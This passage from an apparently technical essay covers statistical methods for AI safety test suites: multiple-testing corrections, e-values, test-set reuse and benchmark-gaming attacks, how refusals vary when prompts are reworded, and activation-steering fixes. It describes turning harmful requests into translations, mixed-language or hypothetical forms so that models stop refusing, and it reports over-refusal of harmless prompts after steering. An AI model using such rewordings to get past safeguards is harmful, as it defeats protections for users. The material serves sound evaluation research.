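Max-T swaps related results together, which preserves their correlation. If 40 behaviours were perfectly correlated, the largest decline would behave like a single test, so the threshold would be equivalent to an uncorrected 5%. If they were independent, the threshold would correspond to a p-value of about 0.00128, close to Bonferroni's 0.00125. A suite that uses separate items for each behaviour is probably closer to independence, so max-T would improve little on Bonferroni. The gain is larger when one answer counts towards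 several behaviours, or when developers compare several candidate versions on the same items.

Arawjo simulated comparisons of that last kind, with 3 to 20 models or prompts, three types of score and true differences ranging from none to moderate. Of 11 approaches to p-values, Romano–Wolf performed well. It repeats the max-T calculation after setting aside the changes already reported. Arawjo recommends it only with 30 or more items, because it was unstable on fewer. The accompanying software, evalstats, uses either Romano–Wolf or Shaffer's procedure, which relies on logical links between tests. For example, if models A and B differ, model C can't be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining comparisons can be a case of no difference. The developers can therefore test each of them at the full 5%.

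For confidence intervals that must all be right at once, Arawjo recommends Šidák's correction, which is almost the same as Bonferroni's. The average coverage of Šidák's correction was at least 95% for every type of score and sample size, and its coverage in the worst single scenario was 89.7%. Max-T intervals did badly on small samples of pass/fail results and outperformed Šidák's only at around 200 items.

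Hierarchical testing uses correlation differently, by pooling related behaviours. Suppose the 40 behaviours form ten groups of four, and each behaviour in one group has five new failures and one new pass. Each behaviour alone has a one-sided p-value of 7/64, or 11%. The group has 20 new failures and four new passes, which gives a p-value of about 0.08% if the items are independent. Each group's share of the 5% is 0.5%, so the developers can report that the group declined. They then test its four behaviours at Bonferroni's threshold of 0.125%, and none meets it, so they can't say which behaviour got worse. Pooling helps most when one underlying change, such as a model becoming more agreeable, affects several behaviours at once.

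### Spending an error budget over releases

If a suite has no planned end, its developers can't divide the 5% allowance for false alarms by the total number of tests. They can instead give each release a smaller share of it than the last. If release t gets the share 1/[t(t + 1)], the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Each share equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), so the first t shares add up to 1 − 1/(t + 1), which is always less than one. The chance of even one false alarm in the suite's whole life therefore stays below 5%.

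The resulting thresholds are very strict. Release 12 gets a significance level of 0.05/156, or about 0.0003, and each of its 95 tests gets about 0.0000034. For a test with 50 independent items to flag a regression, at least 19 items would have to switch between pass and fail, and if exactly 19 did, all of them would have to be new failures.

This method works only if the developers fix the schedule in advance and each p-value is valid on its own. The tests can otherwise depend on one another in any way. A p-value may be invalid if the developers looked at earlier results on the same items before choosing what to change in the new version.

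Few teams need to limit the chance of a false alarm across all releases. If they allow a 5% chance at each release, the chance of at least one false alarm over 12 independent releases is 46%, but the significance thresholds shrink only when tests are added to the suite.

Another option is to control the false discovery rate over time. Foster and Stine proposed alpha-investing in 2008, in which developers start with a fixed allowance of error probability, use some of it on each test, and regain some whenever they report a change. LORD++, a later method in the same family, requires that the sum of all the thresholds used so far, divided by the number of changes reported so far (or by one if there are none), stay at or below 5% (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *e-GAI*). The thresholds can therefore add up to at most 0.05 if no changes have been reported and 0.5 if ten have, but even 0.5 spread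 over 810 tests averages only about 0.0006 per test.

With these methods, if nothing goes wrong for many releases, the budget shrinks until the developers can hardly report anything. This problem, known as alpha-death, is bad for a safety suite because a good record would leave it least able to detect the next failure.

LORD++ also requires each new p-value to be independent of the earlier ones or positively dependent on them. Comparing each release with the previous one can easily break this condition, because a lucky run for version 5 makes it look better than version 4 and then makes version 6 look worse than version 5. Rerunning version 5 on the same items for the second comparison removes the luck of the run, but version 5 may still benefit from items that happen to suit it. Using fresh items for the second comparison would remove both kinds of luck.

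### E-values and repeated looks

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no effect. Developers can calculate one from the items whose results flip between two versions. They start at 1, then multiply by 1.5 for each new failure and by 0.5 for each new pass. If new failures and new passes are equally likely, the average multiplier is 1, so the e-value doesn't grow on average. A non-negative quantity that averages at most 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, so reporting a decline when the e-value reaches 20 limits false alarms to 5%.

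For nine new failures and two new passes, the e-value is 1.5⁹ × 0.5², or about 9.6. This is below the 20 needed to report a decline, although the one-sided sign test gives a p-value of 3.3% on the same results. The advantage of the e-value is that the developers can keep collecting data. By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the probability that the e-value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how long they continue. If they add fresh items and see eight more new failures and two more new passes, the e-value rises to about 62 and they can report the decline.

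Doing the same with ordinary p-values would produce many false alarms. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies of two groups that did not differ, checking the data 100 times as it accumulated. Stopping at the first p-value below 5% gave a false positive in 37.6% of the simulated studies, compared with 2.2% for an e-value procedure. Each check included all the earlier data. If each had used entirely new data, the figure for p-values would have been close to 100%.

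With e-values, the multiplier for each new result must average at most 1, given everything the developers have already seen. They may use past results to choose the next multipliers or even the next items, as some sequential designs do, but they must choose both before seeing the new result. They can't rerun the same items and multiply again, because the earlier answers make the new ones partly predictable.

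E-values can also reveal a slow decline that no single comparison would show. Suppose every release brings three new failures and one new pass on the flattery items. The sign test gives a p-value of 31% each time, so the developers never report anything. The e-value for each release is about 1.7, and multiplying them gives 23 by the sixth release. The developers could then conclude that at least one of the releases made flattery worse, provided that each comparison used fresh items.

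An average of e-values is itself an e-value, regardless of how the tests depend on one another, so the developers can use averages to test many behaviours. In the procedure that Hartog and Lei analyse, the developers report a behaviour only if every group of behaviours that includes it has an average e-value of at least 20. This controls the family-wise error rate at every look. With 40 behaviours, an e-value of 800 for one behaviour is always enough to report it, which matches Bonferroni's p-value threshold of 1/800.

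Zhang and colleagues compared methods that use e-values to control the false discovery rate over time. e-LOND works under any dependence, but its thresholds shrink on a schedule, so it misses many real changes. Their own method, e-LORD, uses the results so far to adjust how much of the error budget goes to each test. It assumes that, when nothing has changed, each new e-value averages at most 1 given past decisions. In a simple version, the developers set each threshold to 1% of the remaining budget, multiplied by one plus the number of changes already reported. Reporting a change on the first test then requires an e-value of at least 2,000. After 100 tests and ten reported changes, the next test requires about 500. The budget still runs down, and Zhang and colleagues offer variants that address alpha-death.

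E-values are not the better choice for a single comparison on a fixed number of items. Hartog and Lei note that p-values can be much more powerful in that setting, and that the better ways of combining e-values generally don't make up for the lost power.

### The case against correcting safety tests

The main objection to all these corrections is that developers will miss real regressions, which then reach every user, to avoid false alarms that may take a few hours to check. Suppose 11 of the 50 flattery items flip and the new version really is worse, so that each flip has a 9 in 11 chance of being a new failure. Without correction, the developers report a decline if at least nine flips are new failures, which happens 68% of the time. Under Bonferroni's correction for 40 behaviours, all 11 must be new failures, and the chance drops to 11%. Under the lifetime budget at release 12, even 11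 new failures would not be enough to report a decline.

But leaving the tests uncorrected can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose three of the 95 behaviours at release 12 really decline, each with a 68% chance of detection. Developers would see about two real alarms and up to five false ones. People who find that most alarms are false may stop investigating them properly. The uncorrected test also misses about a third of these declines, so dropping the correction doesn't make a small suite reliable.

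A non-inferiority test answers the objection more directly, because it requires evidence that the new version is not unacceptably worse. If the developers ship only when the new version passes the test for every behaviour, they need no correction for multiple tests. A version with an unacceptable decline on one behaviour could ship only if it passed that behaviour's test by mistake, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other tests there are.

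Good versions fail too. If nothing has changed and each of 40 independent tests has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that they all pass is about 0.01%. Raising that to 80% with a five-point margin would take about 850 independent items per behaviour instead of 300, or 34,000 in total.

Screening with a lenient threshold and then confirming on fresh items takes fewer prompts. Suppose the developers screen 40 behaviours at a significance level of 20% instead of 5%. In the example with 11 flips, they would flag the decline if at least eight were new failures, which happens 88% of the time. They would also flag up to eight unchanged behaviours on average. They then run 200 fresh items on each flagged behaviour and correct only for the number flagged. With nine flagged, this takes 1,800 prompts and has about a 95% chance of confirming a decline of that size. Because the screening didn't use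 the new items, the corrected confirmation tests keep the family-wise error rate at 5%.

In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) give a small example of why it is useful to recheck a significant result. They tested a measure of hidden reasoning on tasks too simple to need any, and one of eight tests was significant, with a p-value of 0.046. Eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about a third of the time. The result was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and it did not reappear when they ran the model with different software.

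Confirmation can't recover a decline that the screen misses. Suppose the pass rate falls five points because 9% of items newly fail and 4% newly pass. A screen of 50 independent items at the 20% threshold would flag the behaviour only about 40% of the time. To catch declines of that size reliably, the developers would need to add items to the screen or pool evidence across related behaviours or successive releases.

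## What theory proves about reusing one test set

Corrections for multiple tests can fail when a team reuses a test set adaptively, changing its model because of earlier scores. Scores reveal something about the test items, so the changed model depends on those items even if nobody who works on it ever sees one, and the usual guarantees no longer cover its next score. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives the example of a benchmark that a company uses internally to test improvements before deploying them.

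### Models fixed in advance

Suppose the developers already have k finished versions of a model and run each on the same n independent items. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one version's score differs from its population pass rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). The probability that this happens to any of the k versions is at most k times as large. Setting that total equal to δ and solving for ε gives:

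ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With 100 versions, 2,000 items and δ = 0.05, ε is about 4.6 points, so there is at least a 95% chance that all 100 scores are within 4.6 points of their true values. The bound is 3.0 points for a single version and 5.7 points for 10,000. It grows slowly with the number of versions, k, because k appears only inside a logarithm.

The developers can allow for phrasing families by treating each of the 400 situations in the running example as one observation, which gives a bound of about 10 points for 100 versions.

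### When scores guide the next version

The factor of k comes from adding up the chances of error for every version on a list fixed before anyone saw a score. If each score influences the next version, the list must include every version the developers would have built after every possible sequence of scores.

Suppose the developers learn only whether each version passed or failed the suite as a whole. Then there is one possible first version, two possible second versions (one for each result), four third versions, and so on. Over 100 rounds this makes 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 possible versions, and the bound rises from 4.6 to 13.5 points. If the developers instead see the exact score on 2,000 items, each round has 2,001 possible results and the bound is about 43 points, too wide to be useful.

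*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes a tool that tests each new model automatically. Its users must specify whether developers will learn the results, because revealing even a pass or fail reduces the test set's statistical power. If the developers never learn the results, their models can't depend on the test items, and the bound for models fixed in advance still applies.

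### Combining random guesses

A wide bound doesn't prove that errors that large occur, but Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how to produce them without seeing any of the test items. Suppose a test has 2,000 yes/no questions with hidden answers. An attacker submits 100 lists of random answers, sees each list's score, discards those below 50%, and answers each question by a majority vote of the remaining lists.

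The remaining lists agree with the hidden answers about 50.9% of the time on average, by luck. The vote adds up these small advantages. The final list scores about 55% after 100 random submissions and 71% after 2,000, by a rough calculation. It would still score 50% on new questions, because its answers have nothing to do with the questions. The 21-point gap after 2,000 submissions is well above the bound for 2,000 lists fixed in advance, which is 5.3 points.

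In general, the attack raises the score by an amount proportional to √(k/n), so the number of items must grow in proportion to k to keep the error constant. That is no better than writing a fresh test for every model. With 2,000 items, rounding scores to whole percentages would not stop the attack, because it works whenever the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is about 2.2 points.

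A common way of building a model can have the same effect without any intention to cheat. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Their simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test examples and 10,000 variables that were unrelated to the label to be predicted. The analyst picked the variables that correlated best with the label in the training data, kept those whose correlation also held up in the test data, and combined them. With 500 variables selected, the model scored over 63% on both sets, although no model could do better than 50% on new data.

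### Adding noise and Thresholdout

One remedy is to add random noise to the scores. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues justify this using differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one person. An algorithm meets the standard if replacing one person's data barely changes the probability of any output. If replacing one test item barely changes what the developers are likely to see, they can't tailor a model to that item.

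Adding independent noise to every score makes the required number of items grow roughly as √k instead of k. More noise reduces the error from reuse but makes each score less accurate. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no computationally efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² adaptively chosen questions about n items.

Thresholdout, an algorithm by the same researchers, avoids this limit by giving away less information. It needs one set of items that developers may use freely and another that only the algorithm can access. For each new version of the model, it does the following:

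1. It calculates the pass rates on the open and the hidden items.
2. It compares the difference between them with a threshold, such as four points, plus some random noise.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the pass rate on the open items. The developers learn only that the hidden pass rate is similar.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the hidden pass rate with noise added and deducts one from a budget, B.
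5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering, and the developers need new hidden items.

Suppose a version passes 84% of the open items and 82% of the hidden ones. Thresholdout will most likely return 84%. After several fixes aimed at the open items, the pass rates are 93% and 85%. Thresholdout now returns roughly 85%, and the budget drops by one.

The required number of hidden items grows as log k times roughly √B, where k is the number of versions checked and B is the number that do much better on the open items than on the hidden ones. The developers can therefore check very many versions, provided that B stays small.

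In the simulation with useless variables, Thresholdout prevented the false gain. Its threshold was four points, so the accuracy it reported could still be off by about that much. In a second simulation, 20 of the variables did predict the label, and the analyst still found a good model.

However, the formal guarantee requires a far larger hidden set than a suite of ordinary size has. For a tolerance of five points, 100 versions and 95% confidence, the theorem sets the basic noise scale at about 0.006 points. That is too small to hide the effect of a single item, which changes the score by 0.05 points in a set of 2,000. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their simulations used other settings.

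### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where participants submit many models and a leaderboard shows each one's best score. It needs no open items and adds no noise:

1. It compares the new version's score with the best score reported so far.
2. If the new score is higher by more than a fixed step, such as two points, it returns the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. This becomes the new best.
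3. Otherwise it returns the old best again.

If the best score so far is 80% and the step is two points, the method reports 80% for a version that scores 81%, and 82% for one that scores 82.3%. There is no budget to use up, but with two-point steps the best score can rise only about 50 times before it reaches 100%.

The proof works by counting possible histories, as in the pass/fail example above. Most rounds return the old best score, so recording when the best score changed and what it became is enough to describe a whole history. This leaves far fewer possible versions.

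Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, analyse a simpler variant in which developers learn only whether each version beat the previous best. If developers test up to 100 versions on 2,000 independent items and stop after seven improvements, counting the first version as one, there are about 1.1 billion ways to place the other six improvements among the remaining 99 rounds. The bound depends on this number only through its logarithm, so it rises from about 3.8 points for the first improvement to about 8.1 for the seventh. With 50 versions and 5,000 items, Bertran and colleagues calculate bounds from 2.4 to 4.7 points.

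The Ladder's error shrinks as the cube root of log(kn)/n, so halving it takes about eight times as many items. The theoretical limit, which applies even to models fixed in advance, is the square root of log(k)/n, and halving that would take four times as many. In *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), Hardt narrowed the gap with a randomised version whose error shrinks roughly as n^(−0.4), so halving it takes a little under six times as many.

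Choosing the step in advance can be difficult, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version without a preset step, in which a new model must beat the best one by more than one standard error of the difference between them, measured item by item. When they tried the random-guess attack against this version on 4,000 hidden labels, the final score was no more inflated than the best of the same number of random guesses as the attack used, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error grew quickly. The rule corresponds to a significance threshold of about 15%. Blum and Hardt describe it as mainly a heuristic, for two reasons. A model chosen using earlier scores may depend on the test items, which undermines the significance test, and the rule doesn't correct for repeated tests.

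The Ladder is poorly suited to detecting regressions. If the best score so far is 80%, it returns 80% for a version that scores 79% and for one that scores 60%. To see how far a behaviour has declined, developers would have to look at the actual score and lose the Ladder's protection.

The table shows how the required number of items grows with k, at a fixed accuracy, under each kind of feedback.

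| What developers learn | Growth in the required number of items |
|---|---|
| Exact scores, with all models fixed in advance | log k |
| Exact scores, with each model chosen using earlier ones | k |
| Scores with noise added | √k, apart from logarithmic factors |
| Thresholdout's answers, with budget B | log k, times roughly √B |
| The Ladder's answers for a single score | log k |

Going from 100 versions to 400 would therefore require only 17% more test items if the versions were fixed in advance. If developers chose new versions based on earlier scores, they would need about twice as many items when those scores were noisy and four times as many when they were exact.

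### Many scores instead of one

The Ladder protects a test set because submissions rarely set new records. A participant with several accounts can set a separate series of records on each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed to guarantee a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A suite that reports a score for each behaviour also has many separate records, one for each behaviour.

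*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies a leaderboard with d criteria, which users can weight however they like. In each round, a developer submits a model and a user picks a weighting, such as half for refusing harmful requests and half for not flattering the user. The leaderboard reports only the best score so far under that weighting. Both the developer and the user can base their choices on everything the leaderboard has reported.

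Allouah and Duchi prove that, if the number of criteria stays fixed, the required number of items grows as log k, as with the Ladder. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the required number of items grows as √k, the same rate as for a system that must accurately answer every adaptive question. Between these two cases, the number of extra items needed to handle adaptivity grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

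The reason is what they call frontier capacity: the length of the longest possible sequence of models in which each new one beats all the earlier ones by a given margin under some weighting. They illustrate it with three models and two criteria, with lower numbers being better:

| Model | First criterion | Second criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, model 1 scores 0.5 and model 2 scores 0.4, so model 2 becomes the best by 0.1. Model 3 also scores 0.5 with equal weights, so a Ladder that tracked only the average would not reveal its score. But if a user puts all the weight on the second criterion, model 3 scores 0.1 and beats model 2 by 0.3. Each of the three models can therefore be the best by at least 0.1 when it arrives.

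Whenever a model becomes the best, the leaderboard has to report its score, which includes any luck the model had with the items. If an attacker can make every model the best under some weighting, the leaderboard reveals how lucky each one was, and the attacker can combine the lucky models as in the random-guess attack.

With a single score and a margin of 0.1, the longest such sequence has 11 models, with scores from 1 down to 0. When users can choose any weighting, the maximum length grows exponentially with the number of criteria, so about log k criteria are enough to expose all k models. In a simulation, Allouah and Duchi constructed a sequence of 4,096 models with 36 criteria. With 2,000 test examples, the error was more than four times as large as on a leaderboard with one fixed weighting.

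Hiding the scores doesn't remove the √k requirement. Even if the leaderboard names only an approximately best model, an attacker can work out a model's score by comparing it with a series of others whose scores are known.

Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to several criteria. Their Frontier Ladder records a new model's scores, with noise added, only if the model clearly improves on the best so far under at least one permitted weighting. It checks every permitted weighting, not just the one a user has just requested, because a model that does badly under that weighting may be the best under the next one. The Frontier Ladder achieves the log k growth when the number of criteria is fixed, but it can't avoid the √k requirement when there are many.

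### An attack on four benchmarks

To see whether the problem could affect real tests, Allouah and Duchi attacked four public benchmarks for language models using stored results, without running any models. For each benchmark they chose two models with different strengths. They created thousands of "routers", each with a random rule for choosing which of the two models answered each prompt.

They compared two kinds of feedback. With scalar feedback, the attacker saw a router's average score only if it set a new record. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission had been at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. The attacker kept the routers that looked good and combined them by majority vote into a final router.

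Each benchmark's items were split at random into a reused set, which supplied the feedback, and a held-out set. The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the best published average on the reused set and the best average on the held-out set. The table gives the gap's 90th percentile. A false winner is a final router that ranked first against the real models on the reused set but not on the held-out set.

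| Benchmark | Criteria | Gap, Pareto (points) | Gap, scalar (points) | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

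These figures come from 250 trials per benchmark, with 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for each of the others. The final router never ranked first on the held-out set.

The attacker learned much more from Pareto feedback. On HELM Lite, Pareto feedback revealed the scores of almost 13,000 random routers per trial on average, while scalar feedback revealed any scores in almost no trials. The scalar gap there was still two points, so part of every gap in the table is probably ordinary sampling error. This matters most for LiveBench, whose reused set had only 204 items. The difference between the Pareto and scalar gaps is therefore a better measure of what Pareto feedback adds.

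Requiring larger improvements before revealing anything reduced the problem. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point lowered the false-winner rate to 66.8% with Pareto feedback and 8.4% with scalar feedback. Much larger margins also hid real improvements, so the published best scores became less accurate again.

### From the worst case to ordinary development

A suite with one score per behaviour resembles the leaderboard with many criteria. A new version can be the best at refusing harmful requests and mediocre at everything else, and people who weigh the behaviours differently will disagree about which version is best. The running example starts with 40 behaviours, more than the 36 criteria in the simulation. Its developers also see more than they would with Pareto feedback, because they see every score, even for versions that are worse in every respect.

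The resemblance is weaker if the developers only compare each behaviour with its own previous best. Frontier capacity then grows linearly with the number of behaviours instead of exponentially, and the lower bound reaches √k only when there are about as many behaviours as versions.

The number of test items needed also depends on how many versions are tested. Suppose the developers test 100 versions and want scores accurate to within five points. If they choose versions adaptively, using earlier scores, the known lower and upper limits on the number of items that adaptivity requires grow as √k/ε and √k/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, these are 200 and 4,000 items here. For versions fixed in advance, the requirement grows as log(k)/ε², which gives about 1,800. At this scale, theory doesn't establish whether reuse adds much to the requirement. If an automated search tried 10,000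 versions, the first two figures would grow tenfold, while the third would only double.

In Allouah and Duchi's theorem, n is the number of items per task, and a suite like the running example has only 50 items per behaviour. For one behaviour with 50 independent items and 100 versions fixed in advance, the basic bound is already 29 points.

All these results describe either what a determined attacker could do or a limit that no attacker could exceed. Developers trying to improve a model don't usually submit thousands of random variants and combine the lucky ones. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who react only to clear improvements over their previous best are in effect using the Ladder. This could help explain why years of reuse seem to have done little damage on the competition site Kaggle and the image benchmark ImageNet. Allouah and Duchi's theorem weakens that explanation for suites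 with many scores, because developers have many more previous bests to react to.

Bertran and colleagues propose another explanation, that successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words. They had an AI agent develop models using feedback from a validation set, then summarised its method in a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A new agent that received only this prompt and the training data largely matched the first agent's results. A prompt that short can carry little information about the peculiarities of the validation items. The formal bound is still loose, because it allows for every possible 32-token string, and most of those don't describe a method.

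Neither explanation rules out harm from honest work, since the analyst in the simulation with useless variables followed a common procedure and still reported 63% instead of 50%. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development runs into the problem. They say finding out would require tracing which comparisons influenced later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh items.

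## Experiments on whether a fix holds when the prompt is reworded

Fresh test items can also show what a single fix has done. Suppose a model praised a business plan with an obvious flaw, and it points out the flaw after the developers change its instructions. The original item now passes, but users will describe other plans in other words, and the fix may have changed the model's answers to those too.

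### Three ways a fix can fall short

A neighbour is a prompt that is not in the suite but is close to a tested one in wording, structure or meaning. Testing neighbours can reveal three problems with a fix for flattery. The fix is too narrow if the model still flatters users who word the request differently, and too broad if the model now invents flaws in sound plans. It has moved the failure to other prompts if the model now flatters users on reworded prompts that it used to answer honestly.

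Running only the new version can't distinguish a narrow fix from a moved failure, because both appear as flattery on a reworded prompt. The developers need results from both versions on the same neighbours:

| Neighbour | Old version | New version | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed plan, reworded | fails | passes | The fix carries over |
| Flawed plan, reworded | fails | fails | The fix is too narrow |
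| Flawed plan, reworded | passes | fails | The failure has moved |
| Sound plan | passes | fails | The fix is too broad |

These experiments also need a second run of the old version to measure how many results change without any fix. Without that run, a chance failure on a prompt that passed before looks the same as a failure that the fix moved there from another prompt.

### How much wording matters without a fix

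Some failures on neighbouring prompts are unrelated to the fix, because models already respond differently to different wordings. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, using 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks. They put each request into five forms: the original English, a paraphrase produced by machine translation into a distant language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models from 2024 and 2025 received the same texts at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded whether each answer gave useful help with the harmful request.

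Average scores changed little. Of 20 comparisons between a rewording and the original, six were significant after Holm's correction, and in most of those the rewording made the model's answers safer. The only significant increase in unsafe answers came from GPT-4o-mini on the Chinese translations, where 24 answers changed from safe to unsafe and two changed from unsafe to safe.

Answers to individual requests were much less stable. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one other form. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14.9% of requests got an unsafe answer in the original form, and 27.8% got one in at least one of the five forms.

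The share of requests with at least one unsafe answer can only rise as testers add forms of each request, so random variation alone would push it up. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues ran the original wording five times on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Nearly all of DeepSeek's repeated answers were worded differently, but no request on either model went from safe to unsafe. Random variation therefore doesn't explain the result for these two models at temperature zero. The researchers didn't run this check on the other three models.

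Grading errors are harder to rule out. The grader, Claude, agreed well with a human on 185 answers (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). GPT-4o regraded 250 answers and agreed with Claude on 95.2% of them. One of the two graders marked 21 answers unsafe and the other 19, so Claude alone marked either five or seven answers unsafe, or 2% to 3% of the sample. If all of those were mistakes, and mistakes on different forms of a request were independent, the four extra forms would produce false new failures for about 8% to 11% of requests, enough to account for most of the reported effect. This calculation is pessimistic, because agreement with the human was better and a grader that misgrades one form of a request will probably misgrade others. Some of the new failures are still likely to be grading errors.

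A rewording can also change what the user is asking for. The grader judged that 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language prompts kept the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions did. Excluding the rewordings that changed the intent made little difference. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requests with at least one unsafe answer fell from 27.8% to 25.9%.

For 6% to 18% of 250 harmless requests, the five models answered the original but refused at least one reworded version. Developers who test a fix on reworded harmless prompts will therefore find some refusals that the fix didn't cause.

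Models seem even less stable on ambiguous requests. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, wrote 115 requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, worded each in five ways and ran them on 20 models. On average, a model answered all five wordings safely for 53.24% of the requests and all five unsafely for 21.39%. For the remaining 25.37%, it gave both safe and unsafe answers.

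That 25% probably overstates the effect of wording. Most of the models ran at their default temperature, where answers vary by chance. If a model answers a request safely 95% of the time in every wording, a set of five answers will include at least one unsafe answer 23% of the time. Grading was also least reliable on these ambiguous requests. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, the automatic grader differed from the average human score by 0.78, while a single human differed from the others by 0.56.

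Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* how much answers can vary when the wording stays the same. Each of their 285 prompts describes an event that threatens an object more than it threatens a person or animal, such as an e-book reader falling into shallow water where a healthy dog is standing. The model says which it would deal with first. In four runs of each prompt, MiniMax M3 contradicted itself on 75% of the prompts, compared with 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. Testers who had instead run MiniMax M3 once on each of four different wordings might easily have blamed the wording for the contradictions.

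The same researchers then had a language model rewrite every prompt. Two other models checked the rewrites and rejected 23, leaving 262. For each of four models, the researchers compared how often the model put the person or animal first, and on how many prompts it did so at least once in four runs. None of the eight comparisons showed a reliable change.

The test could have missed moderate changes. DeepSeek V4 Pro put the person or animal first in 14.7% of its answers to the original prompts and 11.7% of its answers to the rewrites, and the 95% interval for the change ran from −6.3 to +0.3 percentage points. For Jev 1.13, a model that outputs structured decisions, the interval was −22.3 to +9.8 points. For the other three models, different graders also scored the answers to the originals and the answers to the rewrites, which could have hidden a small shift or created one.

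An average can stay the same while scores on individual prompts change in both directions. The results are therefore compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, who also found average scores much steadier than the results for individual requests. Developers can use an average over many rewordings to check whether a behaviour has changed overall, but a pass on one wording is weak evidence that the model will pass on another.

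A wording that causes a failure once does not always cause it again. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reworded logical reading questions for the model Qwen3-32B and varied the order of the four answer options. Of 32 rewordings that turned a right answer into a wrong one, 28 did so in only one of the four orders tested, and none did so in all four. Multiple-choice questions differ from tests of refusal or flattery, but the finding suggests that developers should try a troublesome wording in several contexts before designing a fix around it.

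It is difficult to say how many wordings are enough. In the five-form experiment, testing one form revealed on average 53% of the requests that failed in any form, and testing three revealed 85%. Those percentages cover only the five forms the researchers chose, three of which relied on the same translation software, so a sixth form might have revealed many more failures.

### PatchBench

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested fixes directly by measuring how models respond to prompts similar to those that caused known failures. They started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections, removed duplicates and unclear requests, and ran the remaining 15,314 on eight open models. WildGuard, an automatic classifier, identified 6,380 unsafe answers that gave the help requested. Another model ranked these by how harmful they were, and the researchers read the top 200 for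 each tested model and kept 50 of them. This left 400 verified failures, each linked to the model that produced it.

For each failure, the language model Mistral Large wrote 29 neighbours. Nineteen keep the harmful request but change its form: ten paraphrases, two translations, three changes of punctuation, three versions with spelling or grammar mistakes, and one with upper and lower case swapped. Of the ten harmless neighbours, five keep the structure of the original request but ask for something innocent, and five use its most alarming words in an innocent question.

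All four fixes in the experiment use activation steering. While the model processes a prompt, software adds a vector to its internal activations (the numbers it computes along the way) to make it more likely to refuse. The model's weights don't change. The methods differ in when and how strongly they steer:

- AST adds the same vector for every prompt.
- CAST adds that vector only when the activations resemble those for harmful prompts.
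- AlphaSteer calculates a vector for each prompt, designed to be close to zero when the prompt is harmless.
- AdaSteer adjusts the strength for each prompt and adds a second vector that counteracts refusal on harmless ones.

The researchers tested all four methods on one model from each of four developers, covering 200 of the 400 failures. They used WildGuard to classify whether each answer was a refusal. The correction score is the share of 20 harmful prompts, the original and its 19 variants, that the model refuses. The preservation score is the share of the ten harmless neighbours that it doesn't refuse. The researchers also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

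| Method | Correction (%) | Preservation (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.28 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.78 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.47 |
| AST | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.09 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.21 |

With CAST, the model refused an average of about 16 of the 20 harmful prompts, up from six. It also refused about three of the ten harmless neighbours, nearly all of which it had answered before. Its MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, so developers who relied on a general test to check for side effects would have missed the damage.

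The 26-point drop in preservation is too large to be due to chance in which failures were chosen. It would be nearly four standard errors even if the ten harmless neighbours of each failure always passed or failed together, leaving only 50 independent observations.

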